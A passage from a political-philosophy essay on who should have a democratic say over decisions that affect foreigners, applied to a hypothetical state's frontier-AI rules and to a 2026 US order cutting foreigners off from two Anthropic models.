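Both parts of the fallback are attractive in the licence example. A could commit by treaty to give a hospital two years' notice before cutting it off, or it could pay the hospital's costs of moving to another system. But somebody has to decide what the loss was worth, and if A decides alone, outsiders still depend on its discretion, so the fallback seems to need a court or tribunal that A does not control. Compensation also works badly for catastrophic harm because nobody can compensate the dead, and a limit strict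 enough to protect foreign publics from every dangerous model might amount to a ban on training.

In a later chapter, *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), Goodin reaches the same conclusion by asking why neighbours should vote together. Living near people usually makes dealings with them more frequent, more certain, deeper and wider in range, and these features make it worth having common rules. In a country as isolated as Japan was before Commodore Perry arrived, proximity, subjection and affectedness all picked out the same people, so it made no difference which of them determined who could vote. Now that people have such dealings at great distances, Goodin thinks the reasons for giving a neighbour a vote extend to some foreigners. He allows that they might vote only on the kinds of law that systematically affect them. A foreign hospital's staff might then vote on A's rules for serving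 models abroad, but not on A's schools.

### Why should being affected earn a say?

Supporters of the all-affected principle have usually given one of three reasons why people affected by a decision should have a part in making it: they need to protect their interests, they have a claim to govern their own lives, or decisions go better for everyone when those affected take part. Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Why the all-affected principle is groundless* (2021), argue that all three fail. They also consider two further reasons, that inclusion secures equal relations between people and that it is fair, and reject both. They conclude that one should either withhold belief in the principle or keep looking for a reason nobody has yet identified.

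The argument may have three weaknesses in A's case. A vote protects a foreign user's interests only if it changes the outcome, and one vote among hundreds of millions almost never does. An enforceable right to notice before A cuts her off would protect her far better. As for governing one's own life, many things affect people without governing them. A rival who opens a better shop across the road may ruin a shopkeeper but does not rule her. Whether wider participation improves decisions is a factual question, and the answer will vary from case to case. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) points out that someone who cares only about maximising well-being might sometimes have to take votes away from people.

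In *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* (2012), Zoltan Miklosi similarly objects that people who argue from global interdependence to global democracy never specify what is supposed to be wrong with affecting someone. The shopkeeper's case makes this objection hard to dismiss, because she has lost a great deal, yet most people would say that nobody has wronged her.

The best reply is probably to ask what entitles A's own citizens to vote. A citizen's single vote protects her interests no better than a foreigner's would. If this defeats the foreigner's claim, it should also defeat the citizen's, which neither side of this debate wants to accept. If votes instead protect people as a group, because politicians ignore groups that cannot vote, then they would protect foreign users as a group too. Goodin argues the same way about proximity when he identifies the reasons for enfranchising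 neighbours and considers who else they apply to.

The reply works against anyone who thinks citizens are given a vote to protect their interests. But others think citizens are given a vote because they live under a common authority that can tax and imprison them. On that view, citizens have a ground for their claim that foreign users lack, so the comparison fails. The charge of groundlessness therefore depends, at least in part, on the disagreement over subjection.

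Warren tries to supply the missing ground by limiting the principle to interests in self-development, which means developing the capabilities one needs to realise one's potential, and self-determination, which means governing oneself together with others. Losing one's food supply, schooling or security counts, but missing a new film because the cinema is full does not. This offers Miklosi an answer by identifying the wrong as effects that amount to domination or oppression. Among A's foreign users, the principle would still cover the hospital's patients but not the holiday planner.

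If what matters about A's ban is that it dominates people or deprives them of something essential, then being affected by it is only a sign of the real complaint. Some writers accept this. Fung and Gray describe a modest use of the principle as a "democratic tripwire", which alerts us when people suffer serious effects and have no influence, after which some other theory may explain what has gone wrong. The objection that the principle has no ground of its own does little damage to this use, because a tripwire only has to detect a problem, not explain it. The objection does much more damage to a claim that foreign users have a basic right to vote in A.

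### Nozick's suitors

Robert Nozick offered a counterexample in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Four men want to marry the same woman. Her choice will greatly affect each of them, and perhaps other people who hoped to marry one of the four. Yet nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. She has a right to decide, however much her decision affects the others.

Supporters of the principle accept the verdict but disagree about what follows from it. Warren thinks the example is no longer a problem once only essential interests count. Self-government rests on the equal worth of each person, and a vote that imposed a husband on someone would violate what makes democracy worth having. Angell and Huseby say that people can direct their own lives only if they have individual rights that no vote can override, and that the principle applies to decisions that are unavoidably collective.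 They also assume that any sensible version will exclude offensive interests, such as an interest in harming others.

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey try to get the same result without a separate theory of rights. They think people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stake in it, and they explain human rights as the limiting case in which only one person has a stake. For example, others have no stake in what a person believes, so they get no power over it.

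This explanation fits freedom of thought better than it fits the suitors, because the suitors do have something at stake. Suppose the woman's stake is 10 and each of the four men's is 3. Together the men have 12 of the 22 units, so they could outvote her if they agreed on a candidate. In most cases her stake is surely far larger than 10, but it would be odd if her freedom to refuse depended on how many men had proposed. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle seems to need some rights that come before the counting of stakes.

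If some rights come first, the question is whether A's government has one. It cannot rely on a laboratory's right to choose its customers, since the ban overrides that right. A's parliament is also not much like the woman, because none of its members is choosing how to live her own life. Warren objects to Nozick's extension of personal autonomy to states for a similar reason. He says that individuals are what matters morally in a democracy, and that a state exists to support their self-government, not to exercise its members' autonomy at everyone else's expense.

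In *The All-Affected Principle and Immigration* (2024), Joseph Carens agrees that the men in Nozick's example should have no vote on whom the woman marries, but he thinks the example hides other people's influence over her choice. When Nozick published it, the law did not allow two women to marry. If two of the four suitors had been women, a democratic majority would already have ruled them out. The institution of marriage also put heavy pressure on women to accept somebody. So even when one person has the right to choose, there is still a question about who shaped her options.

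The same could be true of A's laboratories. Even if each has a right to choose its customers, that right matters so much only because A's laws on property, companies and chip exports have helped a few firms become the only suppliers. A foreign user might accept that she has no say in whom a laboratory serves but still ask for a say in the laws that left her without another supplier.

### A say in proportion to stake

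Dahl worried that some people might deserve more of a say than others, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey think some do. They think equal votes make sense when people have roughly equal stakes, as citizens do in a general election. But when stakes are very unequal, they argue, equal votes let people who hardly care about the outcome overrule people whose lives depend on it. They argue that giving people power in proportion to their stakes respects them equally and supports their autonomy, since people control their own lives better when they have more power over what matters most to them.

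Angell and Huseby illustrate the second ground with three people voting on three proposals. Each person has a large stake in passing a different proposal and a small stake in defeating the other two. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one. If votes are weighted by stakes, and each large stake outweighs the two small ones against it, all three pass and everyone gets what she cares about most.

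There is also an argument from results, which takes the form of a short theorem. Write *I*ᵢ(x) for how well person *i*'s interests do under option x. Let *f* be a function that adjusts these values so that a gain to someone badly off can count for more than an equal gain to someone well off. In a vote between x and y, person *i* gets a vote with this weight:

|*f*(*I*ᵢ(x)) − *f*(*I*ᵢ(y))|

The bars mean that only the size of the difference matters, not its direction. If everyone votes for the option that is better for her, x wins exactly when the combined weight of those who do better under x exceeds the combined weight of those who do better under y. This happens exactly when the sum of everyone's adjusted interests is greater under x, so the vote always selects the better option by that standard. It also can't go in circles, as ordinary majority voting can when one majority prefers x to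 y, another y to z, and a third z to x.

One objection is that if officials could measure all this, they could skip the vote and announce the winner. Brighouse and Fleurbaey answer that one may know how much people have at stake without knowing which outcome would serve their interests. For example, A might know that a foreign hospital depends heavily on a model, but not whether the hospital would prefer it sooner or after another year of safety tests.

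Suppose A has only 100 citizens, each with a stake of 3 in the compute limit, and 900 outsiders each have a stake of 1. The citizens' stakes total 300 and the outsiders' total 900, so if votes were proportional to stakes, the outsiders would hold three-quarters of the votes.

| Who votes, and how | Citizens' votes | Outsiders' votes | Outsiders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens only | 100 | 0 | 0% |
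| Everyone affected, equally | 100 | 900 | 90% |
| Everyone affected, by stake | 300 | 900 | 75% |

Proportional votes favour citizens more than equal votes do, since each citizen counts for three outsiders. But the outsiders still control the result because there are so many of them. For the citizens to have a majority, each would need a stake of more than 9. This may surprise someone who likes proportionality as a moderate compromise, with citizens at the centre and foreigners at the edge. One country's rules on frontier AI affect most of the world, so many small stakes can outweigh a few large ones.

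Warren's restriction to essential interests would change the figures a lot. If all the citizens but only 90 of the 900 outsiders had an essential interest at stake, outsiders would hold 90 of the 390 votes, or 23%. So which interests count may matter more than whether votes are equal or proportional.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept the wider implication and think some kind of world government is needed, because so many issues now have worldwide consequences. They also observe that no election has ever given everyone equal weight. In an ordinary election, citizens have a weight of one and everyone else has a weight of zero, and a state that uses those weights owes some defence of giving non-citizens no weight.

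The proposal also handles children better than the all-subjected principle does. Brighouse and Fleurbaey base proportional power on a more basic principle, that everyone's interests should be represented in proportion to their stake. People who can represent themselves should do so, and trustees should act for children, future generations and others who cannot. Somebody must therefore represent the interests of a sixteen-year-old in A, or of a child not yet born there. This makes the principle very broad, and Bengtson argues in his doctoral thesis that it also requires including the dead.

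It is harder to say who should measure the stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would measure them by a theory of justice, which could give the worst-off extra weight. Angell and Huseby object that people disagree about justice, and that a democracy should let them settle such disagreements by voting instead of building one side's answer into the weights. They would give each person a share of the votes equal to her share of the total stakes, however well off she is. An outsider in the example would have 1/1200 of the votes and a citizen 3/1200.

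One worry about their version is that the rich would dominate. The main owner of one of A's laboratories might stand to lose billions under the compute limit, far more than any foreign patient has. Angell and Huseby reply that the amount of money at stake does not reliably show how strong an interest is. They ground the principle in autonomy, which they think matters more to people who have little of it, so a few poor people who would lose their way of life may together outweigh a billionaire who would lose an investment. They concede that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people. In A's case there is also a practical danger, because whoever sets the weights decides how much power the law's critics have. If A's own licensing office set them, foreign users could reasonably distrust them.

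Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca proposed in 2014 to avoid this by giving everyone in the world the same total voting power, to divide among the places and issues where they have interests. A foreign researcher could use a fifth of hers on A's AI law and keep the rest for elections at home. Nobody would need to measure her stake, because she would reveal it by how she divided her vote. But Goodin and Tanasoca also count a vote in a more powerful state as more voting power. Angell and Huseby object that a Frenchman and a Swede, each with a partner in Australia, might have the same stake in Australian border rules, yet the Frenchman would get a lighter vote there because he already votes in a more powerful country. That seems to equalise power for its own sake, without regard to why people want it.

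The appeal of proportionality depends partly on what one thinks voting is. Torbjörn Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, says it fits best with the view that democracy is a way of aggregating interests, since aggregation must account for how strong each interest is. Someone who sees a vote as a mark of equal standing will be much less willing to give people votes of different weights.

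### Do gains count as much as losses?

The theorem gives the same weight to someone who would gain 1 from a decision as to someone who would lose 1. Many people read the all-affected principle differently, as a protection against harm. Whelan thought supporters offered it in "a spirit of defensiveness", so that people could protect themselves from harms that others impose. Ben Saunders wrote in 2011 that it is far from obvious that people must be given a vote before someone does them a favour, provided that the recipients recognise it as a favour.

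Suppose, in the example, that the compute limit would make every citizen of A worse off through slower growth and more expensive services. It would also hurt 300 of the outsiders, who work for firms that rely on A's largest models. The other 600 outsiders would benefit because they would be safer. If only those who lose may vote, with votes weighted by stake, the citizens have 300 votes and the outsiders have 300. The outsiders' share falls from 75% to 50%, and the 600 people the limit was supposed to protect have no votes.

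Bengtson (2021), in *The All-Affected Principle and the Question of Asymmetry*, argues that gains and losses should both give people a claim to inclusion. He finds that neither of the two main reasons behind the principle, protecting interests and self-government, supports treating gains and losses differently. This seems right. A foreign patient has an interest in getting a treatment she lacks as well as in keeping one she has. And someone who improved her life without consulting her would still be making her decisions for her.

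Another difficulty for the losses-only view is that losses depend on the starting point. Suppose A already has the compute limit and its parliament is considering repeal. Nobody's interests have changed, but the 600 outsiders whom the limit makes safer would now be the losers, and the citizens and the other 300 outsiders would be the winners. If only losers could vote, outsiders would hold all the votes on repeal, though they would have held only half the votes on adoption. Losers would also tend to vote against any proposal, so the limit could be neither adopted nor, once adopted, repealed. A defender could avoid part of this problem by always letting citizens vote and applying the test only to outsiders. But it would still be hard to explain why the 600 should have no vote on whether A starts protecting them and a decisive vote on whether it stops.

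Saunders is still plausibly right that people are usually entitled to compensation for a loss but not for a missed gain. If A cuts off a hospital that has built its work around a model, A may owe it something. But if A declines to offer the model to a hospital that never had it, most people would say that A owes nothing, even if the patients of both hospitals fare equally badly as a result. Goodin's fallback of compensation therefore can't always replace a vote. On Bengtson's view, the second hospital's patients have a claim to a say in A's decision, but they have suffered no loss for A to compensate.

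## Views that reject both principles

Both principles give a person a say because of what a decision does to her. Some theorists doubt that this can settle who should decide. Sarah Song and David Miller argue that people usually need a state to govern themselves together. Thomas Nagel thinks a state owes its members a special justification because it acts in their name. Laura Valentini doubts that one principle could fit every decision. Terry Macdonald keeps the all-affected principle but no longer uses it to define an electorate.

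### Why the demos might stop at the state

Song argues that the members of a demos must be able to govern as equals, which takes more than including the right people. She treats political equality as part of what democracy is, and solidarity, the willingness to make sacrifices for fellow members, as something democracy needs to work. In her view, both principles make equality and solidarity hard to achieve because they call for a demos that is very large and changes from one decision to the next.

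On Song's account, a state can do three things that such a demos cannot. It secures the rights people need to take part as equals, such as free speech and a protected vote. It is the main place where strangers develop solidarity. It also gives each representative a known constituency, which can remove her at the next election. If A put its licence law to a vote of everyone the law affects, somebody would have to register hospital staff in dozens of countries and protect those who live under dictators from pressure over how to vote. This electorate would dissolve after the vote, so it could not remove a representative who had broken her promises to it.

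Miller gives a more exact reason for wanting a stable membership. He understands influence as the ability to move a result in the direction one favours. In a single vote, the majority normally has this ability and the minority doesn't, however fair the procedure. Over a series of votes, influence can even out. If three voters decide three issues by two to one, and a different person loses each time, everyone wins two votes out of three. If they vote together only once, the person who loses has no later vote to win.

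A long series of votes doesn't help the third person if the other two always vote together, because they win every time. Miller therefore wants boundaries to enclose people whose interests overlap. He borrows from Thomas Christiano the idea of a "common world", in which nearly all of each person's fundamental interests are bound up with nearly all of everyone else's. A group like that is unlikely to split into the same two camps on every issue, so a citizen of A who loses the vote on the compute limit may win next year's vote on schools. A foreign researcher who joins A's electorate for the AI vote alone gets no later vote if she loses, and if she wins, she doesn't have to live with the effects on A's economy.

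This argument is strong against redrawing the demos for every decision. Goodin allows a standing electorate for one kind of law, and the argument is weaker against that, because outsiders who regularly voted on A's AI rules would win some votes and lose others. Outsiders now have no vote, which gives them less influence than voting and losing once.

Miller values solidarity for two practical reasons. People are more willing to obey laws they dislike when they trust their opponents to do the same, and majorities who care about the minority are reluctant to force divisive policies on it. He notes that some theorists think almost any group can develop solidarity by cooperating politically over time, while others think the group must share an identity first. If cooperation can create solidarity, a lack of it with outsiders is a poor reason to exclude them permanently, because excluding them helps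 prevent it from developing.

Neither Song nor Miller gives much support to drawing the line at citizenship itself. Song draws it at the state's territory, and Miller's reasons apply to anyone who lives under a state's laws for years. The best case for a demos of citizens therefore supports a demos of settled residents, which gives A's foreign residents a strong claim to a vote or an easy route to citizenship.

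### Changing the law's reach instead of the electorate

Miller's ideal is a body of people who make decisions only for the area they live in, and only on matters that are properly theirs. Oxford City Council decides about rubbish collection in Oxford but not about health services, and this does not obviously make Oxford undemocratic. When a decision goes beyond these limits, one can add voters, but one can also shrink the area the decision covers or take the matter off that body's agenda.

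All three remedies are available for the compute limit. A could give votes to the people who run foreign laboratories and data centres. It could drop its conditions on market access and chip sales, so that the limit applied only to training inside A. Or it could hand the choice of limit to a body that several states jointly control. Rather than give votes to people abroad, Miller thinks states should stop making laws that reach them, except where self-defence requires it, and rely on reciprocal arrangements with other states. He also denies that only democratically made rules can be legitimate. States can negotiate valuable international regulation that no electorate directly controls.

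How much this restrains A depends on how strictly one reads the exception for self-defence. Miller's example is an imminent terrorist attack. A could say that an enormous training run at a foreign laboratory threatens A's people too, but the danger may be years away, and experts may disagree about whether it exists. A strict reading would probably require A to drop its conditions on foreign laboratories and data centres, while a loose one would let A regulate almost any laboratory on earth.

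The ban on serving foreigners already applies only to laboratories in A, so reducing the territory it covers would not help the users abroad who lose a service. They would have to rely on a treaty, or on A giving their interests what Miller calls due consideration.

Miller also warns against assuming that a vote would help outsiders. A majority might carry on as before, or harden its position when newcomers challenge it. But a majority can do the same to many minorities among A's citizens, who still have votes. Miller thinks they need those votes because living under a state's laws exposes them to domination. So his view rests much more on this claim about subjection than on his doubts about what a vote can achieve.

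Someone can accept his three-part framework and still reject his preference for states. Perry, in *Boundaries of Political Communities and the All-Affected Principle*, also argues that membership, territory and jurisdiction need a joint answer, but he starts from the all-affected principle. For him, democracy should regulate social power, the ability that shared beliefs give some people to make others act as they otherwise would not. State coercion is only one form of it. A city or a global body can be a political community as much as a state can, so it is an open question which of them should control the training of large models.

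### Making law in people's name

Nagel (2005), in *The Problem of global justice*, was concerned with economic inequality. Rawls had argued that a society should not let morally arbitrary facts, such as being born to rich parents, determine people's prospects. Being born in a rich country is equally arbitrary. As Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018), a set of course notes on the article, points out, it is fair to ask why Rawls's argument doesn't lead straight to duties of justice towards the whole world. Nagel's answer runs roughly as follows:

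1. A state forces its members to obey its laws.
2. It also makes those laws in their name, and expects them to uphold the laws as their own.
3. Each member is therefore both a subject of the laws and, in a sense, one of their authors.
4. So each can demand a reason to accept the arbitrary inequalities that the laws produce.
5. A state does not make its border law in the name of foreigners or ask them to accept it. It merely enforces that law against them.
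6. So it owes foreigners no such reason, as long as it respects their basic human rights.

Nagel's conclusion is about fair shares, so a theorist must extend it to apply it to votes or AI. An engineer in A who loses his job because of the compute limit is told that the limit is his own people's law, so he can ask why he should bear the loss. A also prevents a foreign patient's hospital from using a diagnostic model, but it doesn't ask her to endorse the ban. On this view, A must show her only that it has not violated her rights, not that it weighed her interests equally with those of its citizens. Nagel also accepted humanitarian duties to relieve extreme need wherever it occurs, so she would have a further claim if people would die without the model and A could easily help them.

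A. J. Julius objected that a ruler could escape this duty too easily. If the duty arises because the ruler claims to speak for those he coerces, he can shed it by dropping the claim and ruling by force alone. A tyrant would then owe his victims less justification than a constitutional government owes its citizens, precisely because he treats them worse. In A's case, parliament could announce that foreign residents must obey the licence law only because the police will make them, and that nobody expects them to approve of it. It would be very odd if this announcement weakened the residents' claim to fair treatment. Harry (2005), in *Nagel's Atlas*, a blog post on Julius's article, reports that Julius shared Nagel's basic assumptions and still concluded that justice is global in scope.

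Nagel's defenders reply that real states almost never do this. States tell the people they govern to regard obedience as a duty, and an announcement by parliament would not change that as long as A's courts kept blaming foreign residents for breaking the law. Nagel read "in their name" broadly enough to include a colonial government that expects its subjects to uphold its laws. This reply seems to protect foreign residents, but it does not protect users abroad, because A never asked them to accept anything.

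A defender of Nagel might say that using force against foreign users without claiming authority over them calls for a different justification, which may be harder to give. A mugger owes his victim her wallet, not an account of why the new distribution of property is fair. Someone who uses force against a stranger normally needs a reason such as defending himself or others. If A coerces foreign users at all, it would need such a reason, and commercial advantage is not one. This reply removes much of the perversity that Julius found in Nagel's view, but it also means that the view demands more in the treatment of outsiders than it first appeared to.

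Rodin (2025), in *Does Democratic Legitimacy Have a Boundary Problem?*, defends a citizens-only account of legitimacy in reply to Abizadeh. He draws on Bernard Williams, a political realist who thought political theory should begin with the problem of securing order, before any moral ideal. Williams held that a state must offer a justification of its power to each person it claims to rule. Rodin argues that Abizadeh's unbounded demos leaves the question of legitimacy undesirably open-ended, and that a democracy can settle it by considering only its own citizens.

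Williams also had an answer to the tyrant who drops his claim to authority. He thought the helots, whom the Spartans held down by terror, were closer to enemies in a war than to subjects. A ruler who relies on terror alone escapes a duty only by losing legitimate authority over the people he terrorises. But most of the people in the licence example are neither subjects nor enemies. A does not claim to govern a foreign user, and she is not its enemy, but she may still depend on what A decides.

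### Is there a general answer at all?

Laura Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, thinks theorists went wrong when they asked who must have a say for a decision to be democratic. She separates the questions of who should decide, how they should decide, and what the right decision is. When a university appoints a lecturer, for instance, the whole department might vote, or a committee might choose with or without outside experts. A wide vote gives more people a sense of ownership, but it could end in stalemate if the department is divided. The best arrangement depends on the university's purpose and local circumstances, and no principle about who is affected or subjected settles it.

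Valentini treats democracy in the same way. She uses the word for a family of institutions, with universal suffrage, free elections and broadly majoritarian voting, that people adopt because in the right conditions they serve equality, security, peace and basic rights. So she would ask which workable division of power over frontier AI best serves those values, rather than which electorate makes A's compute limit democratic. The answer might be A's parliament or a treaty body with expert inspectors.

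In her view, people making a decision should usually consider how it affects others. A's parliament should take the foreign patient's interests into account even if she has no vote. One exception is that a hiring committee should not prefer a candidate because he needs the job most.

She tests her view on two votes of 2016. As an Italian living in Britain, she could not vote in either the Brexit referendum or the American presidential election. She thought the American result would probably affect her more, yet her exclusion from the referendum seemed more unfair. She argues that neither principle explains this well. The all-affected principle would make her exclusion from the American election at least as unfair, and she doubts that she was clearly more subject to British law than to American law, because each state threatened to punish her if she broke its laws on its territory.

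She offers two explanations of her own. First, Britain could easily have let long-term European residents vote, whereas giving a vote to everyone affected by an American election would be impossible in practice. Second, those residents had moved to Britain on the understanding that European citizenship guaranteed their rights, and Britain then changed the terms without giving them a say.

On this reasoning, a foreign hospital that came to rely on a model after A had encouraged foreign buyers can complain that A changed the terms. Valentini admits that the complaint about Brexit is open to challenge, because member states always had the right to leave the European Union. Similarly, a laboratory's contract may allow the laboratory to end the service at any time, though a hospital could answer that A's encouragement gave it reason to expect the service to continue.

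Her appeal to feasibility may excuse A from holding a world election, but it does not excuse A from easier steps, such as hearing from foreign hospitals before it acts. Her evidence is one person's reaction, which she offers only as a provisional starting point. Someone whose island may disappear because of American climate policy might find exclusion from the American election much worse.

Macdonald keeps the idea that affected people should have power, but looks for that power in institutions that already exist, including companies, charities and international networks. She calls her reading realist because she uses it to judge which institutions deserve the support of actual people in their actual circumstances, rather than to describe a perfectly just world. Voting is one way to gain power, but people may also need access to courts, money to organise, or protection from those who want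 to silence them.

Macdonald's main example is the palm oil industry, where companies and villagers dispute the ownership of land, and governments, a complaints office at the World Bank Group and an industry roundtable all take part. Villagers may gain little from a place in a company's own discussions if the company is unable or unwilling to give them what they need. They may gain more from a wider body that can put pressure on the company. Macdonald concludes that people have a claim to inclusion in institutions with a substantial capacity to advance their interests, which are far fewer than the institutions that affect them.

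A foreign hospital might similarly get more from a place on a body that sets terms for medical AI than from one seat in A's parliament. But Macdonald's test can favour the wrong institutions. The less willing A is to serve outsiders, the less they would gain from inclusion there, and so the weaker their claim to it. Julius found a similar perversity in Nagel. Macdonald replies that outsiders can build new institutions to put pressure on the hostile ones. This may work against a palm oil company that needs buyers, but it would be harder against a state that hosts most of the world's frontier laboratories. She accepts that her reading falls short of justice and may strengthen institutions that treat people unfairly.

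### What A would still owe people abroad

All these theorists think there are limits on how A may treat outsiders. The least demanding duty is to respect basic rights, and even Nagel's view includes it. This duty protects foreign publics if A licenses a model in reckless disregard of their lives, but it doesn't protect the holiday planner who loses a convenient assistant.

Miller and Valentini hold that due consideration requires more, because A must give real weight to how its law affects the hospital's patients. In some cases, Miller thinks A should also consult them. A may then decide against them in good faith. A owes the same consideration to foreign publics exposed to a licensed model.

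Neither duty deals with domination, which republican philosophers such as Philip Pettit understand as exposure to someone else's unchecked power to interfere. A hospital is dominated in this sense if A could cut it off at any time and for any reason, even if A always considers its interests and never cuts it off. The hospital lacks a limit on A's power that A cannot remove at will. Miller can deny that foreign users are dominated as much as citizens, since A controls one service and not the whole framework of their lives, but the difference may be small for a hospital with no other supplier.

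A also has a duty to deal fairly with other states, which Miller's reciprocal arrangements would help it meet. If A wants foreign data centres to observe its compute limit, it should negotiate with their governments and accept comparable limits itself. Outsiders could then act through states in which some of them can vote. This would do less for people under dictatorships. And if A's chips have no substitute and A offers to sell them on its own terms, other governments have little to bargain over.

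### Can A be trusted with harms that fall mostly abroad?

Suppose again that A has 100 citizens and that its decisions affect 900 outsiders. Licensing a certain model would make each citizen better off by 3 and each outsider worse off by 1. Citizens would gain 300 in total and outsiders would lose 900, but a parliament that answers only to citizens has an electoral incentive to grant the licence. Miller's comparison with a selection committee does not help here. We trust such a committee to consider the candidates fairly because its members are not competing for the job, whereas A's parliament answers to one of the two groups whose interests conflict.

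A defender of the citizens' demos can point out that adding outsiders would not make the electorate impartial either. If each citizen gained 10, citizens would gain 1,000 in total, more than the outsiders' total loss of 900, but the 900 outsiders could block the licence if everyone had an equal vote. Weighted votes would avoid this result, but somebody would have to measure how much each person stood to gain or lose.

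The defender can also say that A's citizens share some of the danger. If the model might escape control and each citizen faced an expected loss of 4, they would refuse the licence for their own sake. This reply is reassuring about a catastrophe that would affect all countries equally. It is much weaker for harms that fall on countries with weak hospitals or poor computer security, and it gives A's voters no reason to care about foreigners who merely lose access.

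Miller's reply is probably stronger. He argues that when a decision has large effects elsewhere, a different body may need to make it. States could agree on limits and check each other's compliance, and A's citizens would still govern themselves within those limits. This would address the conflict of interest without a world electorate. But it works only if A agrees to be bound, and a state that hosts most of the laboratories has the least need of an agreement. If A refuses every outside limit, it cannot reasonably ask outsiders to rely on its parliament's promise to consider their interests.

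## Is a foreign user who is cut off coerced?

For eighteen days in June 2026, the United States had a rule much like the second part of A's law. The government cut foreigners off from two frontier models, although they had no vote there. It is less clear whether the government also coerced them, because it gave its order to a company and told the users nothing.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 12 June, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, received a letter from the US Commerce Department. From then on, it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the requirement applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

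Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because the order took effect at once and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). American customers therefore lost the models too, although the government had not ordered a general shutdown (CADE Project, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*). Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

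Commerce relied on two legal powers, which another law firm, Mayer Brown, described in an analysis on Mondaq. First, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Second, a regulation lets Commerce require a particular person to get a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach military-intelligence bodies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

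Mayer Brown thought Commerce was using both powers in new ways. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had advised that using software over the internet was not an export so long as the technology was not transferred. Congress was still considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access. Commerce had also never before used a provision about particular countries to require a licence for every foreigner.

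Anthropic said that Commerce's letter gave no details of the danger. According to press reports, an American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, which could let people find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the technique it had seen revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It said that recalling models on such grounds would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set by statute and based on technical facts.

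On 23 June, a customer called Legion sued. Legion is an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", as Business Standard reported in *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, and argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and their foreign staff, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. He withdrew all the controls on 30 June. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to actively look for and address security problems. Users regained access to both models on 1 July. Legion then dropped its claims (Sawicki 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*), so the case left open whether Commerce had the power it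 claimed.

### Coercion and prevention

In 2010, Miller and Abizadeh disagreed about a similar question, whether a state coerces would-be migrants by shutting them out. In *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive*, Miller argued that a state can block someone's way without coercing her. He defines coercion, as quoted in Nguyen's *The Debate of Immigration* (2014), as forcing someone into "some relatively specific course of action" by threatening bad consequences. On this definition, a mugger who demands a woman's cash at knifepoint coerces her, while someone who rules out one of her options and leaves the others open only prevents her from taking that option.

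In Miller's example, Peter asks Jane to a Thai restaurant, and she says she will come only if he picks another kind. Peter can still take her almost anywhere else, and it would be silly to say that she had taken away his independence. Miller thinks a closed border similarly rules out one country and leaves the would-be migrant free to live her life elsewhere, though he agrees that officials coerce her if they handcuff her and force her onto a plane. His category of prevention seems to cover things people already have as well as things they want, since Mendoza (2020), in *Crimmigration and the Ethics of Migration*, takes it to include stopping someone from remaining in a country.

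Prevention still restricts freedom, so Miller thinks it needs a justification, though usually not a democratic one. He also thinks most legal threats are merely hypothetical for most people, because the state is threatening to use force if they do things they have never thought of doing. He denies that such threats affect their autonomy.

Abizadeh (2010), in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, replied that Miller had confused a threat with the force used to carry it out. Canada threatens murderers with life imprisonment. Someone who obeys the law avoids prison but is still subject to the threat. Abizadeh found the same mistake in the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that general and predictable laws do not coerce people who can avoid the penalty. Miller had criticised Hayek for this in 1989.

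Abizadeh then changed the dinner example so that Jane will kill Peter or lock him up if he goes to the Thai restaurant. Peter can still choose from as many other restaurants as before, so on Miller's definition Jane is still only preventing him, but nearly everyone would say she is coercing him. Miller's definition would also exempt much of criminal law from democratic justification, because laws against murder and theft forbid certain acts without requiring any particular act.

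Abizadeh seems right about this, at least when the threat is violent. But his example works because Jane threatens Peter himself. Suppose she instead tells the restaurant's owner that she will burn the place down if he serves Peter. Peter loses the same dinner, but he is in no danger and may never find out why the owner turned him away. Jane has plainly coerced the owner, but it is much less obvious that she has coerced Peter, even if her only aim was to keep him out. In June 2026, Anthropic was in the owner's position and its foreign users were in Peter's.

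### The person ordered and the person targeted

A rule's addressees are those who must obey it and face the penalty for disobeying. Its targets are those whose conduct or access the state wants to control. A law against murder addresses and targets the same people, but the June order did not.

| Group | Did Commerce give it an order? | Did Commerce mean to restrict its access? | Did it lose the models? |
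|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No | It had to stop serving them |
| Foreign staff in the United States | Only through their employer | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign users abroad | No | Yes | Yes |
| American users | No | No | Yes |
| People abroad at risk from misuse | No | Yes, like all foreigners | Only if they used them |

Miller's definition makes it uncertain whether Commerce coerced even Anthropic. Commerce's letter forbade only giving foreigners access without a licence. Anthropic was still allowed to serve Americans, apply for licences or sell its older models. But it couldn't tell its American users from the others, so the only way to obey at once was to switch the models off. A competitor with a good nationality check could have kept its American customers, and on Miller's definition the same letter would have prevented that competitor from serving foreigners without coercing it.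 It would be odd if whether a government coerced a company depended on how well the company could check its users' nationality.

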